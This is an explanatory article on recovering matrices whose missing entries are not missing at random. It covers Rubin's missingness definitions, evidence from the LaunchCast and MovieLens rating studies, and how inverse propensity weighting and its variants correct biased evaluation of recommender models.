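# Recovering a Matrix When Which Entries Are Observed Depends on Their Values

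## What does it mean for entries to be missing not at random?

Matrix completion means estimating the missing entries of a table from the observed ones by assuming that the table has a simple structure. The standard example is a table of film ratings, with a row for each viewer and a column for each film. Each entry is the rating that the viewer gave the film or would give it. Nobody has watched more than a small share of the films, so most of the ratings are missing, and a company that wants to recommend films has to estimate them.

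A table of claims can have the same form. Each row is a reference work, each column is a question, and a cell holds 1 if the work answers the question correctly and 0 if it does not. Someone has to check each answer before filling in its cell, which takes time, so only a few cells hold a verified fact, meaning a claim whose truth a person has checked and recorded.

In both tables, which cells are filled depends on people's choices. A viewer rates what she chose to watch, and a checker may well start with what is easy to check. Ma and Chen (2019) point out in *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion* that most matrix completion theory assumes every cell has the same chance of being filled, independently of the others. When this assumption is false, the observed cells can be a biased sample of the table.

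### Low rank, signal and noise

Without some assumption about the table, the full cells carry no information about the empty ones. The usual assumption is low rank: every row of the table is a weighted combination of a few underlying rows. In the simplest case there is one underlying row, and the table has rank one. Here are three viewers' scores out of ten:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
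| Ana | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Cleo | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Ben's row is twice Ana's, and Cleo's is three times Ana's. Suppose Cleo's score for film C is missing. Ana's score for film C is three times her score for film A, and in a rank-one table the same ratio holds in every row. Cleo gave film A a 3, so her missing score must be 9.

Each cell in the table is the product of one number for its viewer (1, 2 or 3) and one for its film (also 1, 2 or 3). These numbers are latent factors, which are short lists of unobserved numbers for each row and column whose product gives the expected entry. In a table of rank five, each list has five numbers, and the expected entry is the sum of the five products of matching numbers. One of the five might track how much a viewer likes horror and how much horror a film contains, though the mathematics does not depend on that interpretation. A table of 1,000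 viewers and 1,000 films has a million cells, but at rank five, 10,000 numbers are enough to generate them all.

Real ratings do not fit such a pattern exactly. In *Causal Matrix Completion*, Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2021) write the full table as *Y* = *A* + *E*. The signal *A* holds the expected value of each entry given its latent factors, and the noise *E* holds the unpredictable remainder, such as the effect of a viewer's mood or of rounding to whole stars. In the table of claims, the signal might be a 0.9 chance that an encyclopaedia is right about a geography question. The entry is 1 or 0, so the noise is 0.1 or −0.9.

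Two more tables describe the missingness. The mask *D*, which analysts always have in full, has a one for each observed entry and a zero for each missing one. The other table gives each entry's propensity, the probability of observing it, which analysts rarely know.

### MCAR, MAR and MNAR

In *Inference and Missing Data*, the statistician Donald Rubin (1976) used conditions he called "missing at random" and "observed at random" to describe when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to be missing. He had already used both phrases in a research bulletin with the same title (Rubin, 1975).

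Entries are missing completely at random (MCAR) if which ones are observed does not depend on any value in the table. In symbols, P(*D* | *Y*, φ) = P(*D* | φ), where φ stands for the unknown parameters of the process that makes the gaps. A survey firm achieves this if it draws films for each viewer by lottery and every viewer watches and rates the films drawn. For claims, the counterpart is a random audit, in which the auditor checks items drawn with known probabilities, whatever their difficulty. Rubin's 1976 article does not contain the term MCAR, but according to *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013), one version of MCAR is equivalent to his two conditions taken together. Matrix papers usually use the term in a stricter sense, which also requires that every entry has the same propensity and that the draws are independent. A lottery that picks films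 with titles starting with A twice as often as the rest is MCAR in the older sense but not in the stricter one.

Entries are missing at random (MAR) if whether they are observed depends only on recorded information. Seaman and colleagues quote Rubin's condition that the probability of the pattern of gaps must be "the same for all possible values of the missing data". They also quote a formula from Roderick Little and Rubin's textbook, which amounts to P(*D* | *Y*, φ) = P(*D* | *Y*obs, φ), where *Y*obs is the observed entries. Suppose every viewer has rated the first film of a series. The service then asks for a rating of the sequel from nine in ten of those who gave the first film four or five stars and from one in ten of the others. The sequel's observed ratings will come mostly from fans, but the recorded ratings of the first film account for the imbalance. Similarly, a checker might check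 most of the geography answers and few of the chemistry ones, picking at random within each subject.

Entries are missing not at random (MNAR) if whether they are observed still depends on unobserved values after accounting for the recorded information. A viewer who detests horror rarely watches it, so her missing ratings are disproportionately low, and her few recorded ratings may not reveal the dislike. Similarly, a checker might give up on a claim when the evidence is hard to find. If hard claims are more often false than easy ones, errors are more common in the unchecked cells than in the checked ones, even among geography questions alone. This example only illustrates the definition, and whether people verify claims this way would need separate evidence.

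### Why likelihood methods may ignore the gaps under MAR

MAR earns its central place through a short piece of algebra. The likelihood of a set of parameters is the probability of the data under those parameters. Write θ for the parameters of the table, here the latent factors, and φ as before for those of the gaps. The data consist of the observed values and the mask, so the full likelihood is the probability of both. To get it, the analyst takes each possible way of filling the gaps, multiplies the probability of the filled table by the probability of the mask given that filled table, and adds up the results. Under MAR the probability of the mask is the same for every filling, so it comes outside the sum:

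P(*Y*obs, *D*) = P(*D* | *Y*obs; φ) × P(*Y*obs; θ).

Only the last factor contains θ, so the latent factors that make the observed values most probable also maximise the full likelihood, and the analyst can leave the missingness process out of the model. This also requires what Rubin called distinctness, meaning that every value of θ is compatible with every value of φ, so learning how the gaps arose would not narrow down θ. A Bayesian analyst needs the priors on θ and φ to be independent.

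Li (2016), in *A note on the statistical view of matrix completion*, extended this to matrices. If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance everywhere, maximising the likelihood of the observed entries is the same as finding the matrix of a given rank with the smallest squared error on those entries, which is what ordinary low-rank fitting tries to do. The ordinary fit is therefore a valid likelihood method under MAR and doesn't require the stronger MCAR assumption. In a small simulation with 300 by 300 matrices of rank 5 and rank 20, Li found almost no difference in error between MAR and MCAR. At rank 20, the relative error was 0.0626 per cent under MAR and 0.0627 per cent under MCAR in the easiest setting, and 1.3950 per cent and 1.4018 per cent in the hardest.

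That is weak support. Li matched the two designs in the number of gaps and roughly in their layout, and the error formula as printed sums over the observed cells, where a fit should do best. The algebra shows that the analyst is maximising the right function, but not that the maximum is close to the truth when the number of latent factors grows with the table. That requires a separate proof, and most such proofs have assumed MCAR.

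### One label with several meanings

Rubin's definition of MAR lets the mask depend on the observed entries of the table. Many matrix papers use the label more narrowly, for dependence on recorded covariates such as a viewer's age or a film's genre, and call any other dependence MNAR. *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2026), an expanded treatment of the 2021 work, uses the terms this way. In the sequel example, the mask depends on observed ratings, so it is MAR under Rubin's definition but MNAR under the covariate definition. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues let the recorded information include observed outcomes, but their definition of MAR added two requirements that Rubin's lacks, a propensity above zero for every entry and independence between entries.

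They also remark that many papers label both MAR and MNAR data as MNAR, so a method for "MNAR data" may handle little more than unequal propensities. One motivating example in Ma and Chen is a user who is never in London and so rates no London restaurants. If the platform records where its users go, those missing ratings could well be MAR.

Statisticians outside the matrix literature also disagree over whether MAR concerns only the gaps that actually occurred or every pattern of gaps that could have occurred. Seaman and colleagues call the two versions realised and everywhere MAR, and recount an exchange of letters about a study in which a value's chance of going missing depended on the value, but nothing happened to go missing. Daniel Heitjan, who described the study, correctly called the data MAR under the realised definition, and Peter Diggle replied, correctly under the everywhere definition,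 that they were not. Likelihood comparisons and Bayesian conclusions about the data in hand need only realised MAR, whereas the usual likelihood-based standard errors and confidence intervals rely on everywhere MAR because they concern repeated samples.

*Clarifying missing at random and related definitions* (Mealli and Rubin, 2015) renamed the stronger condition "missing always at random" and argued that neither version is in general a conditional independence statement. Matrix papers still tend to define MAR as independence of the mask and the table given the covariates. *Missing data*, a taxonomy of all these definitions, attributes such variable-based definitions to a separate line of work by Karthika Mohan, Judea Pearl and others, which relies on covariates that are always observed.

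### Selection on the signal and on the realised value

MNAR covers two situations that call for different treatment. In selection on the signal, whether an entry is observed depends on the latent factors, and so possibly on the entry's expected value, but not on the noise. A viewer who picks films by genre and reputation selects in this way, because she chooses before she knows how much she will like the film. In selection on the realised value, whether an entry is observed depends on its actual value, including the noise. This happens when a viewer watches everything but posts ratings mainly for the films she loved.

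Suppose a viewer's expected rating for a film is 3, and she will end up rating it 2 or 4 with equal probability. If she decides whether to post before watching, her posted rating still averages 3. If she instead posts every 4 but only one in three of the 2s, three-quarters of the posted ratings are 4s and the average is 3.5. The observed entry is then a biased estimate of the expected value of its own cell. Under selection on the signal, each observed entry is still an unbiased estimate for its own cell, but the observed cells may not be representative of the whole matrix. A fact-checker who favours geography because reference works do well there is selecting on the signal. If he keeps a record only when the claim turns out to be true, he is selecting on the realised value, and every entry he records is a 1.

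Agarwal and colleagues allow the mask to depend on the signal in any way, provided that the mask and the ratings are independent given the signal. Their 2026 version requires only that the noise average zero given the latent factors and the mask. They acknowledge that nobody can test this on the data, so it has to rest on knowledge of how the entries came about. Selection on the signal is easy to confuse with selection on the realised value, as their own illustration shows. They describe viewers who are more likely to rate films they strongly liked or disliked, which in real life sounds like selection on the realised value, but they simulate this without noise, which makes the signal and the realised value identical.

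Selection on the signal can also violate the likelihood argument's distinctness condition, which Li calls trivial. The condition fails if viewers choose films they expect to like, because their tastes then help produce both the ratings and the mask. An analyst who ignores the mask in that case still has a correct model of the observed ratings, given which cells are full, but loses any information the mask contains about taste.

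### Positivity and independent observation

Most methods for MNAR tables make two further assumptions about the mask, and Ma and Chen make both. One is positivity, which means that every entry has a probability above zero of being observed. It fails when a viewer would never watch a horror film, or when the only evidence for a claim was destroyed in an archive fire. Proofs usually require the stronger assumption that every propensity is above some fixed positive number, because the error bounds in this literature grow as the smallest propensity shrinks and become useless when it reaches zero.

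Positivity is a separate condition from MAR in Rubin's sense. If the service in the sequel example asked only the fans, the missing ratings would still be MAR, because the rule uses only recorded ratings. But the other viewers would have a propensity of zero for the sequel. The likelihood argument would still hold, but any estimate of what those viewers think of the sequel would depend entirely on the low-rank model.

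Observations are independent if, once the propensities are fixed, observing one entry does not change the chance of observing another. Independence fails when a viewer who starts a series watches all of it, or when a checker with an atlas open verifies ten capitals in one sitting. In economics it sometimes has to fail, because a state cannot adopt two conflicting policies in the same year, so observing the outcome under one rules out observing the outcome under the other.

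## How far does selection distort what the observed entries say?

Ratings that people volunteer tend to be high. On YouTube in 2009, about 90 per cent of ratings were the highest possible, and ratings in the film data sets EachMovie, MovieLens and Netflix also skew high. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, in *Recommender Systems*, point out that two processes could produce this pattern. Perhaps most people like most items, and every rating has the same chance of being recorded. Or perhaps most people do not like most items, but mainly rate the ones they do like. The observed ratings fit both explanations, so telling them apart requires ratings of items that the raters did not choose.

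### The LaunchCast study

The same group had already collected such ratings from users of LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service, and reported them in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2007). LaunchCast played each listener a personal stream of songs, which the listener could influence by giving the current song one to five stars. The researchers drew 1,000 songs at random from those with at least 500 existing ratings. Between 22 August and 12 September 2006, they asked each participant to rate ten songs drawn at random from the 1,000 and provided a 30-second clip of each.

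In all, 35,786 people took part. The main analysis covers the 5,400 who had already rated at least ten of the 1,000 songs during normal use. These people provided two sets of ratings from the same catalogue, one for songs they had chosen to rate and one for songs picked at random.

Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer among the lottery songs. Marlin and colleagues compared each song's ratings in the two sets using the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The median song had a divergence of 0.875 bits, about the same as between a coin that lands heads 3/4 of the time and one that lands heads 3/8 of the time.

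The gap seems to come mainly from which songs people rated, rather than from people rating more harshly in a survey. In about 1,700 cases a participant had rated the same song both by choice and in the survey, and the two ratings agreed well. But these were all songs the participants had once chosen to rate, so the comparison doesn't show whether a short clip of an unfamiliar song gets a lower rating than the whole song would.

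The study also measured how strongly the chance of a rating being recorded depends on its value. Using 400 participants set aside for the purpose, the researchers estimated this chance, the propensity, for each star value. For five stars, they divided the share of all listener–song pairs that had a five recorded in normal use by the share of fives among the lottery ratings. The table compares these estimates with the participants' own account of their habits. It pairs the survey's five opinions with the five star values, which is natural but approximate.

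| Opinion of the song | Say they rate such songs "very often" | Star rating | Estimated propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 77.6% | 1 | 0.014 |
| Don't like | 64.2% | 2 | 0.011 |
| Neutral | 36.5% | 3 | 0.027 |
| Like | 72.6% | 4 | 0.063 |
| Love | 93.9% | 5 | 0.225 |

A rating of five was about 16 times as likely to be observed as a rating of one, and about 20 times as likely as a rating of two. In the survey, however, listeners reported rating songs they hate slightly more often than songs they like, and neutral songs least often. *Recommender Systems* calls this an apathy effect and traces it to the design of LaunchCast. Rating a song was the listener's only control over what came next, so people had a reason to rate songs they hated but little reason to rate songs they felt neutral about.

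The two columns differ because the survey asked what people do if they hear a song, whereas the propensity also includes the chance of hearing it. LaunchCast used the ratings to choose songs, so it seldom played songs that users hated. Selection therefore had two stages, exposure and then reporting, and most of the dislikes that users would have reported are missing because LaunchCast didn't play those songs.

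The station chose songs partly from ratings already on record, and dependence on recorded ratings is MAR in Rubin's sense. Marlin and colleagues therefore concede that a difference between the two distributions does not prove that the data are MNAR. They also rely on the survey, in which 64.85 per cent of participants said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. If that is true, the mask depends on the missing ratings themselves. The survey answers are self-reports, but they agree with the measurements, and together they make a strong case against MAR on this service.

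The group then tested how much selection harms prediction. They trained a model on about 218,000 self-selected ratings from 10,000 listeners and tested it on 50,000 lottery ratings from 5,000 of them. The model sorts listeners into clusters with similar tastes and predicts ratings from the cluster. When it ignored selection, its lowest average error was 1.21 stars. Adding the five propensities from the table reduced the average error by about 41 per cent, to 0.71 stars.

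The improvement depended on the lottery ratings of the 400 participants set aside, which the researchers needed to compute the propensities. When the model instead learned the propensities along with the tastes, starting from a prior centred on the same five values, it still beat the version that ignored selection, but its result was far from 0.71. It tended to settle on a solution in which almost every missing rating was a two.

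Yahoo! later released data from the study as the data set known as Yahoo! R3. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) describes a training part with over 300,000 self-selected ratings from 15,400 users, and a test part in which 5,400 users each rated ten random songs. The data set became a common test for methods that claim to correct for selection, because few data sets have a random part.

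### Training and test data with the same bias

Adding clusters to the model that ignored selection improved its fit to the self-selected training ratings but slightly raised its error on the lottery songs. A developer who had only the training ratings would have thought the model was getting better.

The usual safeguard is to hold out a random part of the observed ratings, train the model on the rest and measure its error on the held-out part. This detects a model that has memorised its training data but not the effect of selection, because the held-out ratings went through the same selection as the others. Marlin and colleagues give an extreme case in which the system records only five-star ratings. A model trained on them predicts five stars for everything and has zero error on the held-out ratings. If every missing rating is a one, the same model has the worst possible error on the entries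 it was built to predict.

A little algebra covers the less extreme cases. Let δ be a predictor's error on an entry and *p* the propensity of that entry. The true error is the plain average of δ over the whole table. In a large table, the average over the observed entries comes close to Σ*p*δ / Σ*p*, in which each entry counts in proportion to its propensity. The gap between the two is

apparent error − true error ≈ Cov(*p*, δ) / mean(*p*),

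where Cov is the covariance across all entries. If every entry has the same propensity, the covariance is zero and the test is fair. If a predictor errs mostly on entries that people rarely reveal, the covariance is negative and the predictor looks better than it is. If it errs mostly on entries that people often reveal, it looks worse. Holding out a random tenth of the ratings multiplies every *p* by 0.1. That shrinks the covariance and the mean by the same factor and leaves the gap where it was.

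Most evaluations still have this weakness. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) restricts its experiments to three data sets with random exposure or full observation, because the test data in other data sets are typically drawn only from the observed interactions. In KuaiRec, one of the three, the test set is a densely observed block covering 3,327 items.

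### A simulation in which the better predictor loses

The covariance can be large enough to reverse a comparison between two predictors. Schnabel and colleagues showed this with a table in which they knew every entry. They started from MovieLens-100K, which has 100,000 ratings of 1,683 films, and filled in the missing ratings by ordinary matrix factorisation. The completed table had implausibly many high ratings, so they kept the entries in the same rank order but reassigned the stars to match a more realistic published distribution. Their results imply that about 53 per cent of the final ratings are ones and about 2.6 per cent are fives.

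They then hid most of the table again. A rating of 4 or 5 stayed visible with probability *k*, and a rating *r* below 4 with probability *k* × 0.25^(4−*r*). Compared with a 4 or 5, a 3 was a quarter as likely to stay visible, a 2 was 1/16 as likely, and a 1 was 1/64 as likely. They set *k* so that about 5 per cent of the table was visible. In the terms used earlier, this is selection on the realised value.

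Next they built five predictors with known faults and compared each one's true mean absolute error with its average error on the observed entries.

| Predictor | True error | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts 5 for some true 4s | 0.026 | 0.173 |
| Predicts 5 for some true 1s | 0.102 | 0.011 |
| Adds random error, larger for low ratings | 1.306 | 0.912 |
| Predicts 3 for everything up to 3, and 4 for the rest | 1.320 | 0.387 |
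| Predicts one star too few, and 5 for true 1s | 2.579 | 1.168 |

The predictor that errs on fours is about four times as accurate as the one that errs on ones, yet it appears to be about 16 times worse. By construction, each predictor gets exactly as many entries wrong as there are fives, which is about 2,550 out of 100,000 entries. The predictor that errs on ones is off by four stars 2,550 times, a total of 10,200 stars, or an average of 0.102 over all 100,000 entries. The predictor that errs on fours is off by one star 2,550 times, an average of about 0.026.

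Only about 5,000 of the 100,000 entries are visible. They include roughly 865 of the wrongly predicted fours, so the predictor that gets fours wrong has an apparent error of 865/5,000 = 0.173. They include only 13 or 14 of the wrongly predicted ones, because a one is a 64th as likely to be visible as a four. Each of those predictions is off by four stars, so the predictor that gets ones wrong has an apparent error of about 54/5,000 = 0.011. On average, a mistake on a one therefore adds a 16th as much to the apparent error as a mistake on a four, even though it is four times as large.

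When Schnabel and colleagues repeated the draw 50 times, the apparent errors of these two predictors had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so more data of the same kind would not help. The third and fourth predictors also swap ranks, although their true errors are almost equal. The worst predictor still comes last, so a biased test can identify a very bad predictor and still misrank the good ones. Using the known propensities, the researchers recovered the true errors almost exactly by inverse propensity scoring (IPS), which weights each observed error by one divided by its propensity.

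The simulation proves that a reversal can happen, but its severity is partly assumed. The simulation's visible ratings resemble the real MovieLens data, with 17 per cent fives and 6 per cent ones, compared with 21 and 6 per cent in MovieLens. But a milder selection rule applied to better-liked films could produce the same visible ratings, as the two explanations of YouTube's high scores suggest. The experiment's two star predictors are also artificial, since no real model makes mistakes on only one star value.

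### Recent measurements

Most measurements since then show that people and recommenders select what people will like. The measured harm varies with who selects and what the analyst wants to know.

Schnabel and colleagues collected Coat, a second data set that includes ratings of randomly chosen items. They asked 290 online workers to browse a simulated shop with 300 coats, pick the one they most wanted, and then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. On the random coats, ordinary matrix factorisation had an average error of 0.920, and a version corrected for selection had 0.860. On Yahoo! R3, the errors were 1.154 and 0.810. Ignoring selection thus raised the error far more on Yahoo! R3 than on Coat. One possible reason is that the workers had to rate a fixed number of coats, so they could less easily avoid rating the ones they disliked. The comparison is indirect, because a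 poor correction would also leave a small difference. On the same Coat data, *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) reports a large gap between a model's results on the self-selected ratings and its results on the random ones.

When a recommender determines which entries are observed, their average can be far from the average over all entries, even if they rank categories roughly correctly. KuaiRand is a log from a short-video service that sometimes replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared normal and random showings for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. The average watch ratio, a measure of how much of a video people watch, was 0.336 under normal service and 0.133 under random insertion. They attribute about 73 per cent of the average gap to differences within the same video,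 which suggests that the service was good at matching videos to viewers. But when they ranked 38 content categories by watch ratio, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.78 and shared seven of their top ten. Using the normal log to estimate how much people watch a random video would therefore give a figure about 2.5 times too high, but the log would be a reasonable guide to the most popular categories.

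Selection can also favour popular items. According to *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (2026), most high ratings in four public data sets belong to popular items, so the chance that a rating is observed may depend on both the item and the rating's value. The five LaunchCast propensities vary only with the number of stars, so they would miss any dependence on the item.

Smucker and Chamani (2025), in *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives*, found that selection can change how real recommendation algorithms rank. They recruited 51 MovieLens users, ran 22 algorithms for them, and had them judge the recommended films that they had not yet rated. One algorithm, which recommends the films with the most ratings, came 11th when scored on a held-out part of the users' existing ratings. It came 19th when scored on the same users' new judgements, behind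 an algorithm based on average ratings, which it had clearly beaten in the held-out test. A film that nearly everyone has rated is likely to turn up in the held-out part, so recommending it raises an algorithm's score even if the user didn't need the recommendation. The new judgements are not a random sample either, since they cover only films that some algorithm recommended, and for unseen films the users predicted their ratings from a poster and a summary.

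*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the most direct recent measurement of self-selection. In 2023 and 2024, MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they said they had not seen, and collected 26,020 expectations. Members later rated 10.2 per cent of the films they expected to give five stars and 0.6 per cent of those they expected to give one. This ratio of 17 is close to the 16 found on LaunchCast, but LaunchCast's figure relates the chance of a rating to the rating itself, while this one relates it to an opinion formed before watching. It is therefore good evidence of selection on the signal, at least as far as members can judge their own taste. Their expectations typically missed the later rating by 0.61 stars, but errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so the average difference was only 0.02 stars.

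Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether members or algorithms better predict the members' later ratings, and the members did better both before and after weighting to adjust for this strong selection. In the 551 cases where a member rated the film at least a day later, the members' own expectations correlated at 0.69 with the ratings, and matrix factorisation's predictions at 0.54. When the researchers weighted the rated films to resemble the unrated ones, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.53. The weighting assumes that, given the recorded information, the decision to rate does not depend on the rating itself. The weighted estimate also leaves out films with fewer than 195 earlier ratings, because members almost never went on to rate obscure films and no weights that the researchers fitted could make the rated films represent them.

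## How does weighting by the chance of observation remove the bias?

A predictor's apparent error differs from its true error because high-propensity entries are overrepresented among the observed ones. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) corrects this by weighting each observed entry by one divided by its propensity. An entry with a propensity of 0.05 has a one in twenty chance of being observed, so when it is observed it counts twenty times, once for itself and nineteen times for similar entries that were not observed.

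Survey statisticians use the same weights when some households are more likely to be selected than others. Lecture notes from the University of Washington trace the method at least to Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson in 1952. In 2016 Schnabel and colleagues applied it to matrix completion, for the first time as far as they knew. It is still a standard correction for MNAR ratings, according to *PUID* (2026), a paper on recommender systems.

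### The estimate and why it is unbiased

Suppose a table has *N* entries, and let δ, *p* and *D* stand as before for an entry's error, its propensity and its value in the mask (1 or 0). The IPS estimate of the average error is

(1/*N*) Σ *D*δ/*p*.

The sum runs over the whole table, but missing entries add nothing to it, so an analyst can compute it from the observed entries alone. An estimate is unbiased if its average over all the masks that chance could have produced equals the true value. The average of *D* over those masks is *p*, so

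E[(1/*N*) Σ *D*δ/*p*] = (1/*N*) Σ E[*D*]δ/*p*

= (1/*N*) Σ *p*δ/*p* = (1/*N*) Σ δ,

which is the true average error.

The analyst must know every propensity, and each must be above zero. An entry with zero propensity is never observed, so the estimate always leaves out its error, and recovering the entry requires something other than weighting. The proof assumes nothing about the ratings, so the table need not have low rank. It doesn't require independent observations either, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are related. But it treats δ as fixed while the mask varies. Training a model on the same observed entries violates this assumption, because the model has been fitted to those entries, so its errors on them tend to be too small.

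The propensity in the proof is the chance of observing an entry given its realised value. The viewer in the earlier example will rate a film 2 or 4 with equal probability, and she posts every 4 but only one in three of the 2s. If the analyst gives each 4 a weight of 1 and each 2 a weight of 3, he gets the correct average of 3. If he knows only that she posts two-thirds of these ratings overall, he gives them all the same weight and gets 3.5, as he would without weighting. IPS can therefore correct for selection on the realised value, but only if the analyst knows how the chance of observation varies with the rating.

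Sometimes the propensities are known. Schnabel and colleagues give the example of an ad-placement system that controls which ads it shows to whom. When viewers choose for themselves, the analyst has to estimate the propensities.

### An example with 200 entries

Suppose a predictor is exactly right about 100 films that viewers like and off by one star on 100 films that they dislike.

| | Liked | Disliked |
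|---|---|---|
| Entries | 100 | 100 |
| Error on each | 0 | 1 |
| Propensity | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Expected number observed | 50 | 5 |
| Weight of each | 2 | 20 |

The true average error is 0.5. The analyst can expect to see 50 liked entries and 5 disliked ones, which gives an unweighted average error of 5/55, or about 0.09. With IPS, each of the five disliked entries counts twenty times, so the estimate is 5 × 20/200 = 0.5.

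The number of disliked entries varies from mask to mask, and each one adds 0.1 to the estimate. If the observations are independent, the estimate has a standard deviation (its typical distance from its average) of about 0.22, and it falls between 0.3 and 0.7 in three out of four masks. About one mask in 170 contains no disliked entries, so the estimate is zero. About one in 90 contains more than ten, so the estimate is above 1, even though no error in the table is larger than 1.

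The unweighted average varies much less than IPS, with a standard deviation of about 0.04, but it is centered on the wrong value. Its root mean squared error, or typical distance from the truth, is 0.41, compared with 0.22 for IPS.

### Self-normalised IPS

The impossible estimates above 1 occur because the weights do not add up to *N* in every mask. In the example they add up to 200 on average, but to about 320 when the mask contains eleven disliked entries. Self-normalised IPS divides by the actual sum of the weights instead of by *N*:

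Σ(*D*δ/*p*) / Σ(*D*/*p*).

This is a weighted average of the observed errors, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. In the example, it lowers the standard deviation from 0.22 to about 0.12 but introduces a small bias, since the average estimate is about 0.48 instead of 0.5. The analyst also needs to know the propensities only up to a common factor, because doubling all of them scales the numerator and denominator equally.

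Schnabel and colleagues tested the weighted estimate with and without self-normalising in their MovieLens simulation, where they knew the propensities. For the worst of the five predictors, whose true error was 2.579 stars, self-normalising cut the standard deviation of the estimated error from 0.031 to 0.012, with negligible bias. Self-normalising brought no similar gain when they estimated the quality of a ranked list of recommendations instead of the error.

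The analyst can do better than self-normalising by subtracting a constant from every observed error, weighting what is left, and adding the constant back at the end. The estimate stays unbiased for any constant fixed in advance. In *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Jeunen and Gupta (2026) studied the related problem of judging a new recommendation policy from the logs of an old one. They proved that in large samples self-normalising is equivalent to subtracting the true average, which is usually not the best constant.

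In the 200-entry example the best constant is 0.95. The disliked entries have the large weights, and subtracting 0.95 from their errors leaves only 0.05 to multiply by twenty. The standard deviation drops to about 0.05. The gain is this large because every disliked entry has the same error, which would rarely happen in real data. The analyst would also have to estimate the best constant, and using the same data for that brings back a small bias. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalising a convenient default for very small samples. Doubly robust estimators extend the idea by subtracting a separate predicted error for each entry.

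### Why small propensities make the estimate unstable

With independent observations and correct propensities, the variance of the IPS estimate, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

(1/*N*²) Σ δ²(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The factor (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1 for a propensity of 0.5, 19 for 0.05 and 199 for 0.005. In the example, the 100 disliked entries give 100 × 19/200² = 0.0475, and the square root of that is 0.22.

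The variance grows without limit as a propensity approaches zero. Ha, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fine-Grained Dynamic Framework for Bias-Variance Joint Optimization* that this happens for a broad family of unbiased estimators, including IPS and doubly robust estimators, unless they predict the missing errors exactly.

Schnabel and colleagues also give a bound on how far off the estimate can be. With probability at least 1 − η, it lies within

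(1/*N*) √[½ ln(2/η) Σ(δ/*p*)²]

of the true average error, where the sum leaves out any entry that is certain to appear. For the 200 entries and a probability of 95 per cent, the bound is 1.36. That is useless, because the answer has to lie between 0 and 1 anyway. With 100 times as many entries of each kind, the bound shrinks to 0.14, while the standard deviation shrinks to 0.02. The bound is loose because it contains 1/*p*², where the variance contains roughly 1/*p*. It does show that uneven propensities cost precision, even when the expected number of observed entries stays the same.

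Both formulas assume independent observations. Suppose instead that the 100 disliked films form ten series of ten, and that a viewer rates either a whole series or none of it. Each film still has a propensity of 0.05, so IPS is still unbiased. But about 60 per cent of masks now contain no disliked films, and for these the estimate is zero. Most of the others contain exactly one series, which adds ten times 0.1, so the estimate is 1. The standard deviation of the estimate rises from 0.22 to 0.69.

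The usual confidence interval is unreliable when a few heavily weighted entries dominate the sum, because it relies on the estimate following a bell curve. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), which tests these methods on logged advertising data, warns that this assumption probably fails when the inverse propensities are very large relative to the sample size. In its data this happened for banners with four or more slots.

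### What happens when the propensities are wrong

Suppose the analyst uses an estimate *p̂* in place of the true propensity *p*. An entry then contributes δ*p*/*p̂* on average, where it should contribute δ. Schnabel and colleagues write the resulting bias as

(1/*N*) Σ δ(1 − *p*/*p̂*).

The formula defines bias as the true value minus the expected estimate, the reverse of the usual convention, so a positive bias means the estimate is too low on average. If the analyst uses 0.1 when the true chance of observation is 0.05, each disliked entry counts ten times instead of twenty. The average estimate is then 0.25, and the formula gives a bias of +0.25.

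Here is what happens in the 200-entry example when the analyst uses different values for the disliked entries. The value for the liked entries doesn't matter, because their errors are zero.

| Propensity used | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 (correct) | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
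| 0.275 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.41 |

The last row is in effect the unweighted average. An analyst who doesn't weight is assuming that all 200 entries have the same propensity, which is 55/200 = 0.275 because about 55 of them appear. Using 0.1 is wrong by a factor of two, but it is still much better than using 0.275. Schnabel and colleagues make the general point that estimated propensities are useful, even if they are inaccurate, as long as they are better than assuming all propensities are equal.

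Understating a propensity does more harm than overstating it by the same factor. Using 0.025 raises both the bias and the standard deviation, while using 0.1 raises the bias but lowers the standard deviation. A slight overstatement can even reduce the root mean squared error. With 0.06, the error drops from 0.22 to 0.20 because the estimate varies less, even though it is too low by 0.08 on average.

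Overstating the propensity can reduce the error more when the true propensity is smaller. If the disliked entries had a propensity of 0.01, using 0.02 instead would lower the root mean squared error from 0.50 to 0.35. More data remove this advantage, because a larger table reduces the variance but not the bias. With 20,000 entries in the original proportions, using the correct propensity of 0.05 gives a root mean squared error of 0.02, while using 0.06 gives 0.09.

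The same trade-off appears in Schnabel and colleagues' error bound for a model fitted with estimated propensities. The bound adds two penalties to the model's weighted error on the observed entries, one proportional to Σ|1 − *p*/*p̂*| and the other to √(Σ1/*p̂*²). Saito (2019) calls these the bias and variance terms in *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback*. Raising a very small *p̂* increases the first but can reduce the second by more. This suggests that overstating small propensities may help, but does not prove it, because the bound is only an upper limit on the error.

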